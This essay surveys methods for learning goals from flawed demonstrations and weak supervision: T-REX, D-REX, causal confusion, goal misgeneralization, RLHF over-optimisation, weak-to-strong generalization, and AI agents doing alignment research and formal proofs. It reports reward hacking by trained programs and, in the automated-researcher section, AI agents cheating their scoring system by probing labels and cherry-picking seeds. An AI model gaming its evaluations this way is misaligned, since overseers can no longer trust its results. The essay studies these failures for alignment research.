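Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, so poor demonstrations usually lead to poor play. T-REX requires only that better runs earn more than worse ones. A neural network predicts a reward for each moment of a game, and R(i) is the sum of these predictions over run i. The model's probability that run j is better than run i is

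P(j better than i) = exp(R(j)) / [exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))]

Training minimizes the pairwise loss

L = −Σ log P(j better than i)

where the sum covers every pair in which the ranking puts j above i. If the network gives j one point more than i, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. Equal totals add 0.69, and one point less adds 1.31. A flat reward, which the feasible-set method never excludes, therefore loses to any reward that gets the order right.

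This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to a choice between two runs. The error model now describes the person who ranks the runs, and T-REX needs no model of the player's mistakes. The player can make the same mistake in every run, as long as some runs still go better than others and the ranker can tell which.

Twelve runs give only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers trained the network on 6,000 pairs of short clips, assuming that a clip from a better run was better than one from a worse run. The clip from the better run never started earlier in the game than the other clip, which favours rewards that rise as the game goes on. The researchers also hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't use them.

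### Atari games and walking robots

Most of the demonstrators were programs. The researchers saved a reinforcement learning program at various points early in its training, recorded 12 runs of each Atari game, and ranked the runs by their true scores. In a separate test, they showed online workers pairs of these runs and a short description of the game's goal, then used the majority's answers instead of the true scores. The table shows the average score of the best of three trained programs.

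| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

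T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when trained on the true ranking of the demonstrations, and in five when trained on the workers' ranking. In Space Invaders, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with all the aliens destroyed, although no demonstration had got that far. That looks like a correct inference about the goal.

The Q*bert score is less convincing. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the program did well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, so a high score does not prove that the network had worked out the goal. In Pong, the network came to reward long games without a clear winner, and the program still lost, though more narrowly. The program scored nothing in Hero, where the player moves through a maze and has several things to do at once.

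The pattern was similar when human novices gave the demonstrations, which were again ranked by true score. T-REX raised the best score from 875 to 6,869 in Q*bert and from 4,210 to 20,000 in Video Pinball, and it beat the novices in Space Invaders. But it did worse than them in two maze games, scoring 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman and zero against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge.

The researchers also tested simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. The next table gives the distances they travelled. In one version, the researchers ranked the runs in the order the learning program had produced them, which assumes that learners improve over their attempts.

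| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, order of practice | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst runs | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst runs | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst runs | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, with better runs added | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

The Hopper nearly reached the best possible distance after learning only from runs that covered less than a quarter of it. The Ant did far worse than its better demonstrations because its learned reward matched the true reward less closely.

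### Rankings made with noise

Ranking runs can be tedious, and some recordings come without a ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed D-REX, an algorithm that produces the ranking itself. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy take a random action with probability ε. It ranks runs with a higher ε lower, then applies T-REX to the ranked runs. For Atari games, they used five values of ε from 0.02 to 1 and generated 20 runs at each.

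D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Breakout, for example, it scored 95, while the best demonstration scored 59. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q*bert it scored 22,544 against 850, but it did so by exploiting a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that adding noise makes play worse. Some failed attempts violate both assumptions. The chess player who falls into the trap has two moves to choose between and finds the winning one 20% of the time. If she chose at random half the time, she would find it 35% of the time, and if she always chose at random, 50%. D-REX would therefore rank the most successful runs lowest and wrongly infer that her goal is to lose.

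Even when noise does make play worse, the order alone leaves out how much worse. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, point out that D-REX treats noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% exactly like 0%, 50% and 100%. In both cases, they prove, its loss favours a reward for the middle run that is halfway between the other two. They measured the real relationship in ten games and robot tasks and found that an S-shaped curve fitted it very well:

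performance(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

Here x₀ sets where the drop occurs, k sets how steep it is, and c and y₀ set the curve's scale and height. Their algorithm, SSRR, first runs ordinary IRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward. It uses this reward to score noisy runs, fits the curve to the scores, and trains a new reward function to match the curve.

On three simulated robots, SSRR's learned reward had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true reward. The resulting policies earned about 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. However, for both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which would be impossible if the goal were unknown. They also taught a real robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five weak examples. The robot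 succeeded 75% of the time, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the examples and had more spin.

Random noise is a limited substitute for human failure. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, note that its effect depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and that it produces only some kinds of poor performance. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. The runs that noise generates are also all meant to be worse than the demonstrator's, so the reward for anything better is still an extrapolation.

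Robot researchers now build large sets of comparisons from information they already have. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on more than a million runs from 21 types of robot, including many failures. They paired successful runs with failed ones on the same task, and runs that followed the instruction with runs that followed a different one. They also played parts of successful videos backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its work. The model was 32% better than earlier ones at telling successful runs from poorer ones, and robots trained or guided with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative. The method needed no new human rankings, but people had already written the instructions and identified the successes.

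### Two rewards that agree until they matter

Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which a learned reward is certain to produce a policy better than the demonstrations. The demonstrator must fall short of the best possible performance by more than

d + 2e / (1 − γ)

where d measures how differently the new policy and the best policy behave, e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in a single situation already adds 2 to the required gap. A bad demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet, since there is more room for improvement. But e covers every situation, including those that no demonstrator ever reached, and a ranking of poor runs says little about those.

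In an invented example, a game has two features, the distance a player travels and the number of coins she collects. Three beginners' runs score (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and someone ranks them in that order. One reward function counts only distance and another counts only coins. Both give the runs 1, 2 and 3 points, so they reproduce the ranking and have the same pairwise loss, 0.75. Adding more runs in which distance equals coins would not distinguish the two functions, no matter how many were added.

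A stronger player can leave that line.

| Run | Distance reward | Coin reward | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the best demonstration | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 8) | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A program that maximizes distance will choose (6, 0) over (0, 8), and one that maximizes coins will do the opposite. If the person wanted coins, the first program does worse than the worst beginner, even though it doubles the best score under its learned reward. The last column shows a third reward that also fits the ranking but makes both new runs worthless. This is overgeneralization, in which the inferred goal fits the observed attempts but no longer matches what the person intended. The correct reward was among the candidates, but nothing in the ranking favoured it.

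### High accuracy and low success

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* how badly this can turn out even with plenty of data. For each of three simulated tasks, they made 324 runs by adding noise to an expert policy, then paired every run with every other, giving 52,326 pairs per task. They used the true reward to label which run in each pair was better, so there were no labelling mistakes. They then trained a reward network on the pairs, optimized a policy for it, and measured how often the policy completed the task.

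| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon closer to the mouth was almost the same as moving it from front to back. The network learned to reward the front-to-back movement, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, speed was slightly correlated with success in the training runs, so the robot arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward gave 45 points to this policy and 3 to a policy that reached for the target.

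Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the network rewards something that accompanies success instead of what makes a run successful. Testing on further runs of the same kind can't reveal the error, since the misleading feature predicts success there too. The error appears only after a policy has optimized the reward and reached new situations. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds helped a great deal in the reaching task, but someone has to know which features are irrelevant. Removing features did not help in the feeding task, where the spoon's position is relevant but the network used it wrongly.

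### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a program will learn the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Leaving aside cases where the red line blocked the way, it went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. Finding the yellow object and finding the line had earned the same reward in every training maze.

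The program could still find its way around a maze. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from cases where a program stops doing anything sensible in a new situation. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because a capable program can do more harm in pursuit of the wrong goal. They also compare it to the identifiability problem in IRL, because several goals fit the training data in both cases.

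More varied training can help a lot. In the game CoinRun, a program trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run right, and it usually ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to seek them anywhere. But the designers knew that they needed to separate the coin from the end of the level. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers still lack a predictive understanding of how such behaviour arises when training has several stages.

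### Strong optimisation and its remedies

Language model developers train reward models on comparisons between answers, using the same kind of pairwise loss as T-REX, and run into the same problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes over-optimisation as training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality eventually falls. For example, users tend to prefer longer answers, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes, and reward models can pick up this bias.

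One remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward:

R(answer) − λ × log[ P_new(answer) / P_old(answer) ]

An answer that has become ten times more likely than it was under the original model loses 2.3λ points. According to *PIRA* (2025), such limits reduce the exploitation of reward models but often leave some of the model's potential unused. When Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on their robots, performance got worse because the policy exploited the penalty as well. If the original runs are failures, a policy that stays close to them may be safe from a faulty reward, but it is also likely to keep failing.

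Another remedy trains several reward models and combines their scores. In the coin game, averaging the distance and coin rewards gives (0, 8) four points, still more than the best demonstration gets. Taking the lower of the two scores gives it zero and favours a run like (4, 4), which does well on both. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses this kind of worst-case score. Such a score protects against an error only if at least one of the models avoids it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) says that sets of models hold up better when their initial training was separate than when only their final training differs, but that some failures are common to every model in a set.

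The third remedy is to collect new comparisons of what the improved policy does. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds with small language models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a much larger reward model, used in place of people, compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy for it.

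After one round, strong optimization pushed the true score below zero. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive even when the policy had moved just as far from the original. Pooling the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. With the smallest reward models, averaging the models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. With models about twice the size, both averaging and worst-case scores came close to pooling. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

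Tien and colleagues had less success with new comparisons. They added ten fresh runs in each of 50 rounds, and the policy still did badly. This may be partly because the tasks were very different, and partly because they kept adjusting the same policy. Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by going back to the original policy every time, and found that a policy that had already over-optimised was hard to repair.

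New comparisons seem the most promising of these remedies because they add information about the situations where the reward is wrong. A single comparison of (6, 0) with (0, 8) would show whether distance or coins mattered more in the invented game. The other remedies can only make the policy more cautious where the original ranking doesn't determine the reward.

### Who can rank the failures

Ranking failed attempts can distinguish a goal from its opposite, because reversing the reward also reverses the ranking. No amount of the chess player's behaviour could do this. A normative assumption is still needed, but it is now about how people judge rather than how they play. We assume that they usually rank the better run first, which is often easier to believe because people can judge many things they can't do. For example, the online workers didn't have to be good at Breakout to see which program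 played it better.

But the workers who compared the runs did need to know the goal, which the researchers had told them. They also needed to see differences between the runs. In Enduro, they got 59% of the comparisons right, and T-REX learned nothing useful from those comparisons. If every attempt at a task fails outright, someone has to decide which came closer, and the learned reward will reflect that person's idea of progress.

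After people rank the original failures, someone also has to check the reward that a system learns from the ranking. For example, engineers could rank past water-supply plans by how they turned out. If all the cheaper plans in the records were also the more reliable ones, the learned reward might count only cost. To find that out, someone would have to compare the system's new plan with an old one without waiting fifty years to see how the new plan worked. People who can rank the failures may not be able to make that comparison, and a weaker AI model that they trust may not be able to either.

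## Strong language models trained on a weaker model's mistakes

People who supervise a superhuman system will get some of their judgements wrong. To test what a capable model learns from flawed judgements, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a small language model in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained the small model (the supervisor) on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model (the student) on those labels, some of which were wrong. The student had already learned a lot from text, but nobody corrected the supervisor's mistakes for it.

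In nearly every setting, the student was more accurate than its supervisor, which the researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. If the student had copied its supervisor perfectly, it would have been just as inaccurate.

### How much of the gap the students recovered

Burns and colleagues also trained the large model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as a ceiling. They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

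PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the flawed labels did no harm. The PGR doesn't show how large the gap was. A student at 89% also scores 0.5 if its supervisor is at 88% and the ceiling is 90%.

The models came from the GPT-4 family. The results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.

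In the chess puzzles, the student had to find the best first move. It could recover over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing when the supervisor was tiny. Some students did worse than the same model without training on puzzles. Training in stages, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one, helped with the puzzles but did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling.

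Reward modelling, where the student predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is discouraging, because reward modelling is the task closest to how people supervise AI systems in practice. Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

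### Understanding the task or copying the supervisor

Burns and colleagues give two accounts of what the student might learn. The student may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only need to indicate which task people want. Or it may learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including its mistakes.

Students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some mistakes. On the language tasks, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they picked up more of the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the performance gap recovered (PGR), but finding that moment required the correct answers.

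One remedy was to train the student partly on its own opinion:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

If the supervisor gives a claim a 0.8 probability of being true and the student judges it false, which counts as 0, then with α = 0.75 the target is 0.2, so the student learns to stick to its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It assumed that half the claims in each batch were true. The researchers could arrange this in their datasets, but it is often false elsewhere.

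Whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistakes. For example, two supervisors might each label 80% of claims correctly. One makes mistakes at random, so for any type of claim the student sees about four correct labels for each wrong one and can learn the right rule. The other calls every long claim true, and the student can easily learn that rule instead. This is the same distinction as between scattered slips and consistent errors in the Boltzmann model. When Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels with equal accuracy but different patterns of mistakes, the PGR varied widely.

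In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question, so the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the remedy above, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

### How a label differs from an attempt

A wrong label is like a failed attempt because both come from someone who was aiming at the right result, and the observer has to separate the aim from the mistake. But a label contains much less information. If someone marks a false claim as true, her label doesn't show how she reached that judgement or how close she came to the right one. The man with the magazines, by contrast, was visibly heading for the cabinet before its doors stopped him. The chess labels are the most like attempts because each is a move, but each is only a single move.

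The student makes up for this with many labels and with what it learned from text, much as toddlers drew on what they knew about buttons. Labels also have an advantage over attempts, because a person can judge an answer she could never have produced. Ranking a game player's runs was useful for the same reason.

### Supervising only the tasks that people can do

People could avoid giving wrong labels by labelling only what they understand, and then hope that the model applies the same standard to harder tasks. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

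(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100%. This measure is stricter than the PGR in one respect, because it compares the trained model with the same model before training, and a strong model may beat a weak supervisor without learning anything from it. Hase and colleagues also found that easy data could be better when hard data was more expensive or had more wrong labels, but that performance may start to decline when the difference in difficulty is large.

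Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a judge might generalize further than a solver. They trained a model to evaluate solutions to competition problems of levels 1 to 3, then used its scores to train a solver on problems of all five levels. The solver's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones. The test had 500 problems, a little over half of them hard, so the gain on hard problems was about seven more correct answers. The evaluator was more useful for choosing among many candidate solutions, where it helped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

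Burns and colleagues got a less encouraging result with chess. Models they trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but did no better than untrained models on the hardest puzzles. In all these studies, some people could do the "hard" tasks.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

Theorists have since tried to explain how a student can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. A simple geometric example shows the basic idea. Suppose the truth is the point (0, 0), and the student can represent only points on the horizontal axis. The supervisor's labels put the answer at (3, 4), and the closest the student can get to that is (3, 0). The student's squared distance from the truth is 9, while the supervisor's is 25. The difference, 16, equals the squared distance between student and supervisor.

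The student has gained by as much as it disagrees. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general version:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how far the student's answers differ from the labels, and ε is a remainder that the theory has to keep small. The paper also criticizes earlier analyses of this kind because they often assume that the student can represent the truth and don't explain why a larger student usually helps. If the truth were at (0, 4) in the example, the student's disagreement with the labels would take it further from the truth.

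*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes from this kind of geometry that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. A supervisor at (4, 1) has an error of 17, compared with 25 for the supervisor at (3, 4). But its student ends up at (4, 0) with an error of 16, while the other supervisor's student has an error of 9. The student filters out mistakes that it can't represent and inherits the others. So a panel of experts could supervise a model worse than less accurate people would, if the experts' mistakes were the kind that a model learns easily.

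A student that could represent every point on the paper would go straight to (3, 4) and gain nothing. This is worrying because a more capable model can presumably represent more human mistakes. Such a model may still do better than its supervisor if training stops before it learns those mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore recommends against training for too long, and its bounds require a fairly good supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that most explanations rely on a student that can represent more than its supervisor, has stronger constraints on its complexity, or stops early. It studies a student without these advantages and finds that the number of fresh examples the supervisor labels matters. Much of this theory concerns simple models such as linear regression, so it shows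 how the effect can occur better than it predicts the effect's size in a large language model.

Other researchers have looked for practical ways to filter out the mistakes. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activity to decide which labels to trust, because confidently wrong labels do great damage when the task changes. This works for an AI supervisor, but nobody can read a person's internal activity in the same way.

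*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that copying a weaker model directly lowers the student's performance and damages abilities it already had. Its method instead takes the difference between a better and a worse supervising model and applies it to the student. Like a ranking of poor runs, this difference indicates which direction is better without training the student to match either model.

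### Labels from the model itself

If a strong model already understands the task, it may not need a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score

U = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − contradictions

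The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests the labels all follow one concept. Calling every claim true would also make the labels predictable, so the algorithm subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as accepting two different answers to the same maths problem. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. Then it repeatedly picks an example, uses the model to find the most probable label given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if it falls, to avoid getting stuck.

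The table shows the accuracy of models trained on these labels and on labels from outside.

| Task | Outside labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

The outside labels were correct by the standards of each test, except in the third row, where they came from crowdworkers. The researchers included the blog task because models are much better at it than people, who got 60% right.

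They also used the method to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, starting with 5,000 pairs of answers that the pretrained model had labelled itself. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. A reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison doesn't directly measure what people would think of them.

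The method can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. To show this, the researchers imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and asked a model which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance at guessing her preference. The model could not have learned what she liked from anything it had read, but a few labels from her, even with some mistakes, would probably have revealed it.

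ICM may also be more complex than necessary. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared it with simpler methods in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. One of these methods repeatedly shows the model its own previous labels as examples, and produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

### When another concept stands out more

A model left to choose the concept may choose the wrong one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that the usual tests understate this risk. Using two Llama 3.1 models, they built harder tests for methods that use no labels and for methods that learn from easy examples.

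In one test, the model had to pick which of two maths solutions was correct, and the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, the model had to judge whether public statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

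The second challenge was to recognize malicious computer commands after training on almost entirely safe data. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method rated a safe sequence of commands as safer than a malicious one. Guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no method that relied on those commands scored above 0.75. A method that learned only from easy true-or-false statements about numbers scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

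The third challenge mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods' confidence was about as high on the opinions as on the maths. Combining methods helped in some tests, but not reliably.

These are serious problems for the methods in the study, though some of the datasets were artificial. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or methods that retrain the whole model. They point out that weak-to-strong methods rely on confidence in a similar way, so some of the same problems probably apply. They are most concerned that people would use these methods where they have no correct labels, and so might not notice that a model had learned to judge something else.

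### Nine AI agents try to close the gap

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues recently had nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 do research on the weak-to-strong problem. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

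The human baselines are a small replication of the earlier work. Most of them recovered only about a fifth of the gap, about twice what Burns and colleagues usually found for reward modelling.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, amounts to an error model of the supervisor. It estimates how often the supervisor mislabels different kinds of examples and combines this with the student's own opinion by Bayes' rule. In an invented example, the student gives answer A a probability of 0.9 of being the better one, but a supervisor who is right 70% of the time prefers B. Then

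P(A is better | supervisor prefers B) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

The student therefore trains on a label that favours A. If the student had given A a probability of only 0.55, the label would have been 0.34, favouring the supervisor's choice instead.

When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the result improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, as in the example with 0.55. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, by making the model choose between A and B in a single word.

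The methods transferred better to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. These figures are probably more informative than the 0.97, because the agents could submit answers to that test as often as they liked and so gradually fit their methods to it.

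Some agents also cheated. They tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, or changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On maths problems, one agent ignored the supervisor and told the student to pick the most common answer. None of the human researchers had predicted these tricks, though Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries.

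The agents needed a score, which required correct labels to calculate. Anthropic replies that if a method worked across many domains, it could be used to train agents to judge tasks with no clear score. This plan is reasonable, but its last step depends on a generalization that nobody could measure directly. In Anthropic's later study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude found fixes for ten kinds of bad behaviour, and the best ones still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence that automated findings can carry over to bigger models, although the study did not involve weak supervisors.

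### What may change with superhuman models

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic. Their students had never learned to predict what small language models say, so the supervisor's mistakes may have been hard to copy. Future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. Larger students copied less, which is somewhat reassuring, but these students had little practice at imitating their supervisors. When copying was easy, almost all of the benefit disappeared. Canavan and colleagues' maths test supports the same concern, since a remark about what one character believed was enough to mislead most methods.

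Supervising only easy tasks avoids wrong labels, and using the model's own labels removes the need for human ones. With either method, the model may still judge hard cases by what people would believe rather than by what is true, because the two standards give the same answers on easy cases. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether people's mistakes affect a strong model differently than a small model's mistakes do, for example by having third-graders supervise the strong model.

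Their other main worry was that the intended concept might be less prominent in a superhuman model. The student models' training data probably included many discussions of science questions like those in the tests, which would make the right concept easy to elicit, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work to train a model on.

To address this, they tested image models that had learned from pictures alone, without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The better of two students reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so its PGR was 0.42. This shows that a student can improve on its supervisor even when its earlier training didn't include the task. But the categories were ordinary ones that people had chosen and could recognize.

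A model assessing the fifty-year water plan would have read plenty of opinions about what makes a good plan. After training on engineers' judgements, it might rate plans by how well they would work or by how much engineers would like them. The two ratings would agree on most ordinary plans but differ on the ones engineers misjudge, which are the plans for which people would most need the model's help.

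## AI solutions to mathematical problems that people had failed to solve

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859. Nobody proved it until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did so with the company's AI model, Claude. Mathematics is therefore a case where people attempted tasks for generations and then completed them with AI. But the AI systems did not infer any goals from the earlier attempts, because people gave them written problems.

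*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of setting its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem. There were originally seven of these famous mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize. The agents resolved one of them, on fluid flow, in about 88 hours.

Earlier human work still supplied useful methods. The fluid proof completed an approach that two mathematicians had been developing for several years, and the Riemann proof appears to draw heavily on modern number theory. But because the problems were written down and answers could be checked reliably, nobody needed a model of how mathematicians go wrong. The main risk was that the written problem might not be the one people wanted solved.

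### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s), to all complex numbers s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part ½. The positions of these other zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread.

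Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof has been checked, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read Alpöge's proof.

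In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps. Several programs then checked that file, including Lean's kernel, the small program that has to accept every proof. Outside developers wrote some of the other checkers in different programming languages, which makes it less likely that all the checkers had the same bug. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which covered the roughly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results behind the main theorems and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

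Some of these precautions are a response to AI. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers that year. People began to worry that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, much as some of Anthropic's research agents had exploited their scoring system. Breitner has not seen an agent try this with Lean unless asked to. He nevertheless built a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. It was one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof.

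In the robot studies, someone usually had to watch the runs and recognize a success. Lean checks proofs automatically, even ones that nobody has read, which makes it an unusually strong form of oversight for a superhuman task. Outsiders may still need help to use it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that Anthropic asked the post's author to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

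### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

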